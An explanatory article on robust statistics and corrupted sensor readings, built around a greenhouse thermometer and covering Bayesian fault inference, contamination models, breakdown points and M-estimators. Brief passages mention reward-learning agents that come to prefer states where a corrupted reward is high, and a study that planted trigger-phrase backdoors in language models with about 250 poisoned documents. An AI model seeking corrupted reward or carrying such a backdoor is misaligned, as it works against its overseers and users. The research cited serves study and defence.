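# When should a learning agent treat its own observations as corrupted?

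## What it means for an observation to be corrupted

An agent learns about the world through readings, such as a thermostat's temperature measurements, a doctor's lab results or a historian's witness accounts. Most readings are slightly off, and these small errors largely cancel out. But occasionally the agent gets a reading that is very improbable given what it believes about the world. Either the world is not as the agent thought, or something went wrong in producing the reading, and the agent has to decide how much to change its beliefs in response. Astronomers were already taking positions on this problem in the 1830s, and statisticians, engineers and philosophers of science have since faced their own versions of it.

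A greenhouse controller reads a thermometer once a minute and works the heating and vents to hold the air near 20 °C. Its last five readings are 19.7, 19.9, 20.0, 20.2 and 35.2 °C. The thermometer's normal error has a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, so about two thirds of its readings fall within 0.3 degrees of the true temperature and about 95% within 0.6. The fifth reading is about fifty standard deviations above the other four. The controller has to decide whether the air is really that hot and whether to open the vents. If the air is still at 20 °C, opening them chills the plants. If the heater has jammed on, leaving them shut may let the crop overheat. Averaging the five readings doesn't help, because it gives 23.0 °C, which isn't the air temperature in either case.

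### The channel

An observation is corrupted when it comes from something other than the process the agent intends to observe through. "Channel" here means everything between the state of the world and the reading the agent receives: the sensor, wiring, software, memory and, when the agent relies on someone's word, the informant.

The definition covers the whole channel because a good sensor can deliver a corrupted reading. Maxim Integrated's *DS18B20 Programmable Resolution 1-Wire Digital Thermometer* (2019), the data sheet for a common digital thermometer, gives error limits of ±0.5 °C at three standard deviations over most of the range a greenhouse would need. But the chip's temperature register holds 85 °C from power-up until the chip completes its first measurement. A controller that reads the register too early receives 85 °C, which is well within the chip's working range, even though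 the sensor is working correctly. The chip also sends a checksum, a number computed from the stored data so that the receiver can detect transmission errors. The checksum for the false reading will be correct because the wire delivered exactly what the register held.

A reward signal can be corrupted, just as a temperature reading can. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, where a sensory error or a software bug can make the observed reward differ from the true one. Such an agent may come to prefer situations in which the error gives it a high reward, whereas a thermometer fault does not usually lead the controller to seek out the conditions that cause it.

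On this definition, whether a reading is corrupted depends on where it came from, not on how wrong it is. Engineers often define faults by accuracy instead. *Benchmark Datasets for Fault Detection and Classification in Sensor Data*, for example, defines faults as data points that do not accurately represent what the sensor monitors. The two definitions differ on a thermometer that is stuck at 20.0 °C when the air happens to be at that temperature. Its readings are accurate, but the agent learns nothing from them.

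### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for weighing explanations against each other. The agent starts with a prior for each hypothesis, the probability it gives that hypothesis before the reading arrives. Each hypothesis also has a likelihood, which is how probable it makes the reading that the agent in fact received. Multiply prior by likelihood for every hypothesis, then divide each product by the sum of all the products. The result is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis once the agent has taken the reading into account. With H for a hypothesis, r for the reading and a vertical bar for "given":

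P(H | r) = P(H) × P(r | H) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all the hypotheses)

Suppose the controller compares three hypotheses about the fifth minute using only the fact that the reading was above 30 °C, which keeps the arithmetic short. The priors and the 0.5 are invented for illustration.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air near 20 °C, channel working | 0.9989 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
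| Air near 20 °C, channel faulty | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.83 |
| Air above 30 °C, channel working | 0.0001 | about 1 | 0.0001 | 0.17 |

A fault is five times as probable as real heat. Both were improbable before the reading, but the reading has ruled out the most probable explanation, so only their relative probability matters. If the same thermometer gave the same reading on a hot afternoon with the vents stuck shut, and the prior for air above 30 °C were 1 in 100, the products would be 0.0005 for a fault and 0.01 for real heat. Real heat would then have a posterior of about 95 per cent.

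The posterior depends just as much on the prior probability of a fault, and an agent may have little idea what that should be. In *Sensor Faults*, Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan looked for faulty readings in data from real sensor networks. Faults affected fewer than 0.01 per cent of the samples in a six-month dataset and close to 20 per cent in a three-month one. Using those rates in the first calculation instead of 1 in 1000 gives a posterior for a fault of at most one third with the lower rate and 99.9 per cent with the higher. Even this calculation makes the method look slightly better than it is, because faulty samples tend to come in long runs, so the rate per sample is not the chance that a channel which worked a minute ago has just failed.

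### Five causes that look alike

"Fault" and "real heat" are still coarse categories. At least five different things can lie behind a surprising reading.

Ordinary noise is the everyday error of a working thermometer. It easily explains a reading of 20.9 °C, but if the errors follow a normal distribution, it cannot plausibly explain 35.2 °C. With such errors, about one reading in 370 falls more than three standard deviations from the truth, so a controller that reads once a minute gets roughly four such readings a day from noise alone.

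The reading may also be rare but true. The heater may have blown hot air across the thermometer, so that the air there really was at 35.2 °C for a few seconds. In that case the channel worked correctly, but the controller would still be wrong to treat the reading as the temperature of the house.

Some faults are momentary. Sharma and colleagues show a humidity sensor that returned a single sample about three times as high as its neighbours, after which its readings returned to normal. Such spikes can come from short circuits or from software errors in communication or logging.

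Lasting faults are more varied. In the same collection, a chlorophyll sensor in a lake began to report four to five times the actual concentration because of a faulty converter board, and an accelerometer grew noisier when its supply voltage dropped. Those readings at least look odd, but a calibration error that adds a constant amount to every reading leaves the daily rise and fall of temperature intact. Sharma and colleagues described detecting such errors without true values or a model of how the sensor should behave as an open problem. A learning agent can absorb an error of this kind into its beliefs. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), a simulated agent received readings with a constant offset of 600 megawatts, and its belief drifted by 490 megawatts. A language model kept producing fluent explanations of the agent's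 actions, which cited the false readings and the drifted belief but did not indicate that the channel had failed.

Last, the world may have changed. For example, the heater may have jammed on and raised the air to 35 °C, where it will stay. At the fifth minute, the agent can't tell this apart from a thermometer that has slipped off its hook onto a heating pipe, although later readings can help separate some of these cases.

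### What the agent sees and what it infers

In *Rejection of Outliers* (1960), the statistician F. J. Anscombe distinguished three sources of variability. Suppose an investigator wants to know the heights of the people employed at a particular place. Inherent variability is the variation that would remain even with perfect measurement, because people differ in height. Measurement error comes from using the instruments and, in Anscombe's definition, from arithmetic mistakes made later in processing the recorded measurements. Execution error is any other gap between what the investigator meant to do and what happened, such as measuring a visitor, measuring something other than height, or choosing a biased sample.

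People tend to forget execution error, in which a working sensor measures the wrong thing. The thermometer on the heating pipe measures the pipe's temperature correctly, but its reading is corrupted because it was supposed to measure the air.

Anscombe then distinguished outliers from spurious observations. An outlier has an abnormally large residual, meaning that it lies far from the value the rest of the data would predict. A spurious observation is one affected by an abnormally large measurement or execution error. The five greenhouse readings are enough to show that 35.2 is an outlier, but whether it is spurious depends on how it was produced, which is usually, in Anscombe's words, "a matter of conjecture". The gust of hot air produces an outlier that is not spurious. A thermometer stuck at 20.0 °C while the air warms to 25 °C gives spurious readings that are not outliers, so a search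 for distant values will miss them. Their lack of scatter reveals the fault, since a working thermometer would vary by about 0.3 °C from one reading to the next. Sharma and colleagues therefore flag a sensor as stuck when the standard deviation of a run of readings is zero. They concede, though, that where nobody knows the true values, "fault" strictly means a departure from what the analyst expected.

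The distinction also determines what the agent may forget. If the agent could be sure that a reading came from a gross error nobody can now correct, Anscombe thought it could discard the reading and all memory of it, because the observation had failed and left nothing to report (unless the errors themselves were of interest). If the outlier came from the inherent variability of the thing under study, leaving it out of an average might still make sense, but the summary of the data should mention it. Since the agent is seldom sure of the cause, it is safer to keep a record of the reading.

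Anscombe's scheme fits the greenhouse imperfectly. He had in mind repeated measurements of one fixed quantity, but a jammed heater changes the temperature itself. He also assumed that whatever spoils one observation does not affect the ones around it, whereas a slipped thermometer spoils successive readings.

### What the agent can do

Five responses are open to the controller, and they lead to quite different temperatures.

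| Response to the fifth reading | Estimate of the air temperature |
|---|---|
| Keep it and average all five | 23.0 °C |
| Give it a tenth of the weight of the others | 20.3 °C |
| Leave it out | 19.95 °C |
| Measure again | none until the new reading arrives |
| Revise the model | about 35 °C, if the revision is "the heater has jammed on" |

An agent that suspects a reading should usually measure again first. Anscombe assumed that an investigator would check or repeat a suspect reading if possible, and would consider rejecting it only if not. The DS18B20 takes at most 750 milliseconds to make a new measurement, a delay unlikely to harm crops. Repeating the measurement with the same thermometer exposes a momentary fault but not a lasting one, so the agent should also check other sources. DataONE's *Identify outliers*, a guide for people who manage environmental data, recommends comparison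 with nearby stations or redundant sensors, and advises against removing any outlier without checking whether it represents a true phenomenon.

Some agents must act before they can check a surprising observation. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) describes driving agents that compare each observation with the prediction of a learned world model. An agent with several sensors ignores those that make the observation most surprising, and an agent with only one can reject the observation and act on its prediction instead. The method preserved performance under many kinds of noise. In the multi-sensor tests, though, the experimenters injected the noise and always left at least one sensor untouched, which made surprise a good guide to faults. If a heater jammed, a controller that followed the same policy would reject the correct temperature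 readings and keep acting on its prediction of 20 °C. Anscombe compared rules for rejecting readings to fire insurance, because they slightly reduce accuracy when all the readings are sound but limit the damage from faulty ones.

An agent can leave out a reading without hiding it. In *I Defy the Data!*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) proposed that scientists who keep a theory despite a contrary experiment should do so openly, admit that the two are incompatible, and make replicating the experiment a priority. He considered this acceptable when one experiment contradicts the theory, but not when several do.

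Revising the model is the least definite of the five responses, because the agent's model covers both the greenhouse and the channel. Shinohara, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference*, point out that the two possible revisions require opposite treatment of the reading. An agent that blames the world should hold its old belief less firmly and give the reading more weight than usual, while an agent that blames the channel should give the reading less weight.

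### Why the reading cannot assign the blame

The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, explained why no single reading can settle the choice. To use an instrument, a physicist has to accept some theory of how it works, so a prediction about a reading never follows from the hypothesis under test alone. If the prediction fails, the physicist learns that the assumptions behind it contain "at least one error", but not where the error is.

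His example concerns polarized light, which vibrates in a single direction. F. E. Neumann held that this direction was parallel to the plane of polarization. Otto Wiener worked out that, if so, two crossing beams should produce a pattern of light and dark bands. He looked for the bands with a photographic plate, found none and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the blackening of the plate tracks the intensity of the light, and that the intensity tracks the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that anyone willing to give up the assumption about kinetic energy could keep Neumann's hypothesis.

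In the greenhouse, the prediction "the next reading will be close to 20 °C" assumes that the air is at 20 °C, the thermometer is hanging in that air, the chip has finished measuring and the software has converted the number correctly. A reading of 35.2 °C means that at least one of these assumptions is false, or that the fault lies in a background belief nobody had thought to list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes how, when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory, dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, which does not exist.

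Duhem's argument is about logic, and it does not imply that every assumption is equally likely to be wrong. Bayes' theorem can calculate how likely each explanation is, as it did in the greenhouse calculation, which gave a fault a probability of 83 per cent. The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that this does not solve Duhem's problem, and that scientists solve it by testing the auxiliary assumptions separately from the main hypothesis. A Bayesian can correctly answer that the result of a separate test is more evidence to include in the theorem. But Mayo's objection still has force against the greenhouse calculation, because its conclusion depended on invented priors and was reversed when different ones were chosen.

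Some channels allow more separate testing of their parts than others. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient without taking the patient apart, rather than a watchmaker, who can examine each wheel by itself. A greenhouse keeper can test some parts separately. She can take the thermometer down and put it in melting ice, where it should read 0 °C. If it reads 15 °C, she has found the fault. If it reads 0 °C, she has ruled out the sensor and the software, at least at the time of the test, but she still does not know whether the thermometer was touching the pipe before she moved it.

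## Models of how observations go wrong

An agent that has only a stream of readings can't test its sensor the way the greenhouse keeper can test her thermometer, so it has to assume something about how readings go wrong before it estimates anything. A contamination model makes this assumption precise by specifying which readings may be corrupted, by how much, and whether the corruption can depend on the other readings. Statisticians often call the source of the corruption an adversary, though the corruption may not be deliberate. They imagine an adversary to work out the worst case, since a method that withstands one also withstands a loose wire that spoils the same share of the readings.

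### Huber's model

The standard model dates from 1964 and carries the name of the statistician Peter Huber:

P = (1 − ε)F + εQ

F is the distribution of readings that the process of interest would produce, Q is the distribution of corrupted readings, and P is the distribution of readings the agent receives. If the contamination rate ε is 0.1, each reading has a one in ten chance of coming from Q. Q can be any distribution: it might put every corrupted reading at 85 °C, scatter them over the whole scale, or be almost identical to F.

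A radio link that garbles an occasional message fits this model fairly well. The agent must know the general form of F (in the greenhouse, a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C around an unknown temperature) and a ceiling on ε. It does not know Q or which readings came from Q. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, apply the model to an agent that learns by trial and error. With probability ε, the reward this agent sees comes from an arbitrary distribution, which may change over time and depend on past events.

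In this model, each reading is corrupted with probability ε, so the fraction of corrupted readings in a small batch can easily exceed ε. With ε = 0.1, a batch of 50 readings contains five corrupted ones on average, but about 38 per cent of batches contain more than five. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) modifies a standard estimator for this reason. The rate can also differ between readings. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) gives each data point its own rate, because large medical datasets often combine records from institutions that make mistakes at different rates.

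### Adversaries who see the data

In Huber's model, the corruption ignores the good readings and can only add false ones. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) defines a harsher model, called strong contamination. The process of interest first produces n clean readings, then an adversary inspects them all and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary values. For example, a greenhouse manager might go through the temperature log before an inspection and rewrite the worst tenth of it. He can remove the overheated hours from the record, which Huber's model does not allow. The agent again has to know a ceiling on ε and the form of F. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) notes that the strong model also covers the case where nobody tampered with the data but the agent's assumed F is slightly wrong.

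For some problems, seeing the data gives the adversary little extra power. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, studied how many readings an agent needs to decide between two known distributions. They found that an adversary who sees the data is about as harmful as one who doesn't but controls a slightly larger share of it. Being able to remove readings as well as add them helps the adversary at most as much as doubling ε. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves a much more general equivalence. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) finds a sharp separation between the two adversaries. These last two results are compatible because the equivalence assumes the agent can collect a larger sample, while the separation is in how large a sample the agent needs.

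### Corruption budgets

Another approach limits the total amount of corruption over time. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) considers a learner that repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the payoff of the one it chose. The corruption in a round is the largest change the adversary makes to any option's payoff, and the sum over all rounds may not exceed a budget C. One of the paper's examples is click fraud, where a bot repeatedly triggers an advertisement without clicking on it, making it look unprofitable and helping a competitor's advertisement. Corruption can also be unintentional, as when building work next door temporarily makes a restaurant less pleasant.

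Such a budget limits the size of the errors as well as their number. If the greenhouse thermometer has a budget of 15 °C for a day, one reading could be wrong by 15 °C, or all 1,440 could be wrong by about 0.01 °C. Either way, the day's average moves by at most about 0.01 °C, and if the same budget covers a month, the monthly average moves even less. A fixed budget therefore does little harm to an agent that only averages, but an agent that decides what to observe next is more vulnerable. Lykouris and colleagues describe a standard algorithm that tries every option in turn and permanently drops those that look worse. A few corrupted payoffs at the start can make it drop the best option.

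Whether the agent has to know C depends on when the adversary acts. The algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues does not need C as an input, but their adversary has to choose the corruption before the agent's choice is drawn. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) considers an adversary who acts after seeing the choice. This adversary can save its corruption for rounds when the agent tries an option it rarely tries, because a single reward then has a large effect on the agent's estimates. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) shows that an upper limit on C is enough against this kind of adversary, but that an agent without one cannot in general have the same guarantee. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), C limits the number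 of errors rather than their total size. At most C human judgements reach the agent reversed, and the agent cannot detect them by asking for the same judgement again.

The number of corrupted observations is sometimes a better measure of the danger than their fraction. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of several sizes on data that included documents meant to make the model misbehave whenever a trigger phrase appeared. About 250 such documents were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. One plausible explanation is that the clean documents contain no information about the trigger phrase. Close to 100 per cent of the data on how to respond to that phrase was therefore corrupted, even though the overall contamination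 rate was tiny.

### The error that no amount of data removes

Under Huber's model with a fixed contamination fraction ε, two different states of the world can produce exactly the same distribution of data. An agent therefore cannot always get arbitrarily close to the truth by collecting more readings, as it could if they were all clean.

The total variation distance between two distributions measures how different they are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event, so it is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no readings in common. For example, suppose two normal curves have a standard deviation of 1 and means 0.28 apart. The event that separates them best is a reading above the midpoint between the means. Its probability is 0.556 under the curve with the higher mean and 0.444 under the other, so the distance is about 0.111, or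 one ninth.

Now let ε be 0.1 and suppose the agent receives 1,000 readings, about 900 of them clean. If the lower mean is the true one, about 400 clean readings fall above the midpoint and 500 below, and the adversary puts its 100 readings above. If the higher mean is the true one, about 500 clean readings fall above and 400 below, and the adversary puts its 100 below. Either way, the agent sees about 500 readings on each side. If the adversary also spreads its readings in proportion to the gap between the two curves, the two cases match at every value. A million more readings would let the agent estimate P more precisely but wouldn't help it determine which mean is true, because P is the same in both cases.

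In general, the adversary needs a Q₁ and a Q₂ that satisfy

(1 − ε)F₁ + εQ₁ = (1 − ε)F₂ + εQ₂

The corrupted parts have to make up the difference between the clean parts, which is (1 − ε) times the total variation distance between F₁ and F₂. The adversary controls only a share ε of the probability, so it can succeed whenever the distance is at most ε/(1 − ε), which is one ninth when ε = 0.1. For two normal curves with unit variance and means δ apart, the distance is 2Φ(δ/2) − 1, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal quantity falls below x. Setting this equal to one ninth gives δ ≈ 0.28, so any single number the agent reports will be at least 0.14 from the true mean in one of the two worlds. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, gives this minimum error for any ε below one half as Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))) and shows that the median, the middle value of the sorted readings, attains it.

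For the greenhouse thermometer, these figures have to be multiplied by its standard deviation of 0.3 °C.

| ε | Largest distance the adversary can hide | Gap between the means, in standard deviations | Unavoidable error, in standard deviations | Unavoidable error in the greenhouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.004 °C |
| 0.10 | 0.111 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.04 °C |
| 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.13 °C |
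| 0.40 | 0.667 | 1.93 | 0.97 | 0.29 °C |
| 0.50 | 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

An error of 0.04 °C would not matter to a grower, so a 10 per cent contamination rate is tolerable if the agent uses a good estimator. At 50 per cent, the adversary can supply a complete second set of readings centred on any temperature, and the agent cannot tell which set is real. At lower rates, in the worst case, the false readings lie among the genuine ones rather than appearing as outliers.

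The unavoidable error also depends on what the agent knows about F. These numbers assume that F is a normal curve. Diakonikolas and Kane show that if the agent knows only that the variance of F is limited, the unavoidable error is proportional to √ε, which is much larger than ε when ε is small. Under this weaker assumption, rare but genuine extreme values can affect the true mean, and the adversary can imitate or hide them. Maity and Mitra prove that their reward-learning agent has an unavoidable error of the same order.

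*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls Huber's model "quite pessimistic" because some error remains however much data the learner collects. Restricting the corruption can remove this permanent error. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) considers records in which the adversary can alter the outcome but not the variables that predict it. The error then shrinks as data accumulate, though extremely slowly.

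### When every reading shifts

A thermometer that always reads 2 degrees too high corrupts every reading, so in Huber's terms ε is 1 and the agent has no clean readings for comparison. Each reading is the true temperature plus the offset plus noise, and the distribution of readings depends only on the sum of the temperature and the offset. Air at 20 °C with no offset therefore produces the same distribution as air at 18 °C with a 2-degree offset, and no statistic the agent computes from the readings can distinguish the two cases.

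The agent therefore needs outside information about how large the offset could be. If the data sheet's three-standard-deviation limit of ±0.5 °C describes an offset that differs from chip to chip but stays constant within each chip, the offset has a standard deviation of about 0.17 °C. Averaging 1,000 readings of air at a steady temperature reduces the effect of noise to 0.01 °C but does not reduce the 0.17 °C uncertainty from the offset.

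A shift is much easier to find when it affects only some of the readings. Wallace's 1980s paper *On the identification of outliers in a simple model* discusses a model in which all the outliers are shifted by the same unknown amount. If the shift is large, the readings form two clusters, and the distance between them gives its size. Wallace thought the model applied to few real problems. Similarly, if one of eleven thermometers in a greenhouse is 2 degrees off, only one reading in eleven is corrupted at any minute. If all eleven came from the same badly calibrated batch, every reading would be corrupted, and ε would be 1 again.

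### Can the agent learn the contamination rate?

Under Huber's model, an agent cannot determine ε from its readings, because Q may equal F and clean data are therefore compatible with any contamination rate. An agent can estimate the rate only if it assumes something about what corrupted readings look like. Wallace estimated it by assuming, in one version, that false readings spread evenly over the whole measuring range. *Density estimation with atoms, and functional estimation for mixed discrete-continuous data* (2025) estimates the share of readings that repeat exact values in otherwise continuous data. The false 85 °C reading that the thermometer chip holds after power-up would be roughly this kind of contamination.

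An agent that does not know ε can still produce nearly the best possible estimate, but it has much more trouble determining how accurate that estimate is. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, study an agent that knows only that ε is at most 5 per cent and wants error bars that hold at any corruption rate up to that ceiling. Because the error bars have to allow for corruption that may not exist, their width shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(log n), where n is the number of readings, even if every reading is clean. Ordinary error bars halve when n is four times as large, but these halve only when n is raised to the fourth power, for example from ten thousand to ten million billion.

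If an agent guesses the contamination rate ε even very slightly too low, its test can become useless. Vallinayagam and colleagues constructed pairs of distributions for which such a test's two error probabilities add up to 1 as data accumulate, which is no better than guessing. They chose these distributions to show how badly a test can fail, so most tests will be less fragile. Overestimating ε slightly is safer, but it can greatly increase the number of readings the agent needs.

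### Faults that come in runs

An agent can know the contamination rate ε exactly and still be wrong about how the corrupted readings are spread over time. Suppose the greenhouse controller acts on the median of the last five readings, and 1 per cent of readings are false and far too high. If faults occur independently, three or more of the five are false about once in 100,000 minutes, or once in ten weeks. If the same 1 per cent arrives as a single 100-minute failure about once a week, the median is wrong for about 100 minutes every week, which is a thousand times as often.

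Assuming that faults are independent also distorts the Bayesian calculation. The first reading above 30 °C made a fault five times as probable as real heat, with products of 0.0005 and 0.0001. If the next reading is also above 30 °C, an agent that treats faults as independent multiplies 0.0005 by itself and gets 0.00000025, while the product for real heat, which would last, stays at 0.0001. The agent then calculates that real heat is 400 times as probable as a fault. But if faults usually persist once they begin, a broken thermometer would be expected to give the second high reading too, and a fault remains about five times as probable as real heat.

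Runs of corrupted readings are especially harmful when the quantity being measured is changing. *Kalman Filtering with Adversarial Corruptions* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that tracks a changing state from one noisy reading at a time. If fewer than half the readings are corrupted, and at random times, the agent can perform nearly as well as one that knows which readings to ignore, even when an adversary chooses the false values. Chen and colleagues prove that strong guarantees are impossible if the adversary also chooses the times. In the greenhouse, 144 corrupted readings, or ten per cent of a day's total, would almost all have good readings on either side if they were scattered over the day, but in a single block they would leave the controller without information for nearly two and a half hours, during which the temperature can drift far without being detected.

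More than a hundred people were injured on Qantas flight 72 in 2008 after its flight computers acted on false sensor data. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *In-flight upset* (2011), the Airbus A330 had three units that measured, among other things, the angle at which the wings met the air. If one of the two main values departed sharply from the others, the flight computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well for isolated spikes, but one unit developed a fault that kept producing spikes until someone switched it off, and the computers could not handle spikes 1.2 seconds apart. They used the false angle and pitched the aircraft's nose down, which threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. The rule had caused no other such accident in over 28 million flight hours, and its designers had tested it extensively,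 but they had not fully considered the effect of frequent spikes from a single unit.

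## Breakdown points: how much corruption an estimate can survive

The A330's flight computers could cope with isolated spikes but not with frequent ones. An estimate computed from a batch of readings has a similar limit, which statisticians measure with the breakdown point. This is the smallest fraction of corrupted readings that can push the estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. As Davies and Gather recount in *Breakdown and Groups* (2005), Frank Hampel introduced the notion in his 1968 doctoral thesis, and David Donoho and Peter Huber gave it a simpler form for finite samples in 1983.

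In the finite version, an adversary takes a sample of n readings and replaces k of them with any values. The breakdown point is the smallest fraction k/n that lets the adversary move the estimate arbitrarily far. Suppose the fifth greenhouse reading should have been 20.1 °C, so that the clean readings were 19.7, 19.9, 20.0, 20.1 and 20.2. Their mean is 19.98 °C. The false reading of 35.2 raised it to 23.0, and a false reading of 5,000 would have raised it to 1,016. Because one bad reading can move the mean arbitrarily far, the mean's breakdown point is 1/5 for five readings and 1/n for n readings, which shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

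The median of the five readings is 20.0 °C, whether the fifth is 35.2 or 5,000. With two false readings, the median still lies between 19.7 and 20.2, because at least one sound reading is at or above it and at least one is at or below it. With three, the adversary can put the median anywhere. The median's breakdown point here is 3/5. In general, an adversary has to corrupt half the readings, rounded up, to move the median arbitrarily far.

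The median fails abruptly. *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* describes a game in which a player moves the points of a sample, one at a time, from around 0 to 100. The median hardly changes for the first nine moves, then jumps to about 100 on the tenth. An agent that follows only the median gets no warning that one more corrupted reading will ruin its estimate.

A high breakdown point limits the damage that a minority of readings can do, but it doesn't identify which readings are bad. The median is 20.0 °C whether the thermometer produced a false 35.2 or the heater has jammed on and 35.2 is the only reading that reflects the present temperature.

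### Why half is the limit

Suppose an averaging method's estimate shifts along with the data, so that if every reading goes up by 5 degrees, the estimate does too. No such method has a higher breakdown point than the median. The mean and the median both shift this way, and an agent that doesn't know in advance roughly where the answer lies would normally want a method that does.

Take four clean readings, 19.7, 19.9, 20.0 and 20.2, and let the adversary corrupt two of them. It can add 100 to the last two, which gives

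19.7, 19.9, 120.0, 120.2

or it can subtract 100 from the first two, which gives

−80.3, −80.1, 20.0, 20.2

The second sample is the first with 100 subtracted from every reading, so the two estimates must differ by exactly 100. At least one of them is therefore 50 degrees or more from the estimate the clean readings would have given. The same argument works for a shift of any size, so with a shift of a million, one of the estimates would be off by at least half a million.

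The general proof works the same way. Let T be the estimator, x the clean sample and k at least n/2. Add c to the last k readings of x to get a sample y, and subtract c from every reading of y to get a sample z. Then y differs from x only in the last k readings, and z differs from x only in the first n − k, which is no more than k. The adversary could have produced either sample. Since T(y) − T(z) = c, either T(y) or T(z) is at least c/2 away from T(x), and c can be as large as the adversary likes. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, give a more general version and say that Hampel clearly knew the idea by 1975.

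An estimator can avoid the limit by giving up the property the proof relies on. *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* mentions the extreme case, a "stupid" estimator that returns the same number whatever the data. A controller that always reports 20 °C has a breakdown point of 1 and is useless. Davies and Gather also allow a more reasonable option, which is to use prior knowledge of the possible range. If the greenhouse can't be colder than −10 °C or hotter than 50 °C, the controller can cut off its estimate at those values, so that no amount of corruption can push it past them. But the estimate can still be 30 degrees wrong, which would kill the crop.

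Without such knowledge, the agent has to assume that most of its readings are sound, and it can't check that assumption from the same readings. The assumption is also stronger than it looks, because sensors can fail together. The median of eleven thermometers in a greenhouse can tolerate five independent failures, but if six of them share a power supply, a single fault can corrupt the median.

### How far a single reading can pull

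The breakdown point describes the worst that can happen under heavy corruption. The influence function describes the effect of a very small amount. If F is the distribution of clean readings, the agent mixes in a tiny fraction ε of readings at a single value x and divides the resulting change in the estimate by ε:

IF(x) = limit, as ε goes to 0, of [T((1 − ε)F + ε at x) − T(F)] ÷ ε

In a large sample of n readings, one additional reading at x moves the estimate by about IF(x)/n, where IF is the influence function. For the mean, IF(x) is the distance from x to the mean, so it has no upper limit. A bounded influence function is a common requirement for calling an estimator robust. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) explains that a bounded influence function also keeps the approximate bias bounded when the true distribution is close to F.

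The median has a bounded influence function, but it is a crude instrument, because it uses only the order of the readings and ignores how far apart they are. Huber proposed a compromise. The mean is the value θ at which the residuals, the differences between the readings and θ, add up to zero. Huber's estimator first passes each residual through a function ψ:

ψ(x₁ − θ) + ψ(x₂ − θ) + … + ψ(xₙ − θ) = 0

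A residual counts in full up to a cap, commonly 1.345 standard deviations, and any larger residual counts as if it were at the cap. The thermometer's standard deviation is 0.3 °C, so the cap is 0.40 °C. The reading of 35.2 °C therefore raises the estimate by as much as a reading 0.40 °C above the estimate would. The resulting estimate is 20.05 °C, and it would be the same if the reading were 5,000 °C.

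Estimators built from an equation like this are called M-estimators. In a redescending M-estimator, ψ rises at first and then falls back to zero, so readings beyond some distance have no effect. John Tukey's biweight is one example, with a cut-off that is usually 4.685 standard deviations, or 1.4 °C in the greenhouse. It gives the fifth reading no weight and produces an estimate of 19.95 °C. However, the equation now has more than one solution. 35.2 °C also solves it, because at θ = 35.2 the fifth residual is zero and the other four readings are beyond the cut-off. The agent has to choose between the solutions, for example by starting its search at the median or taking the solution with the lowest total penalty, where the penalty ρ is the function whose slope is ψ.

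| Estimator | Breakdown point | Influence of a reading 3 sd away | Influence of a reading 50 sd away | Efficiency on clean normal data | Greenhouse estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1/n | 3 | 50 | 100% | 23.0 °C |
| Median | 1/2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 64% | 20.0 °C |
| Huber's estimator | 1/2 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 95% | 20.05 °C |
| Tukey's biweight | slightly under 1/2 | 1.38 | 0 | 95% | 19.95 °C |

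The influence figures are in standard deviations and assume clean, normally distributed readings. The breakdown points of the last two estimators follow from results in Huber's *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* (1984). The breakdown point is one half if ψ never decreases and has an upper limit, and typically slightly less if ψ falls back to zero and the penalty ρ is bounded.

Estimators with this protection are less efficient than the mean on clean data. The median's efficiency is 64 per cent, so it needs about 157 readings to be as precise as the mean of 100, while Huber's estimator and the biweight need about 105. Anscombe's comparison with fire insurance fits well here, and five extra readings in a hundred are a small sacrifice for an agent with any real chance of receiving a bad one.

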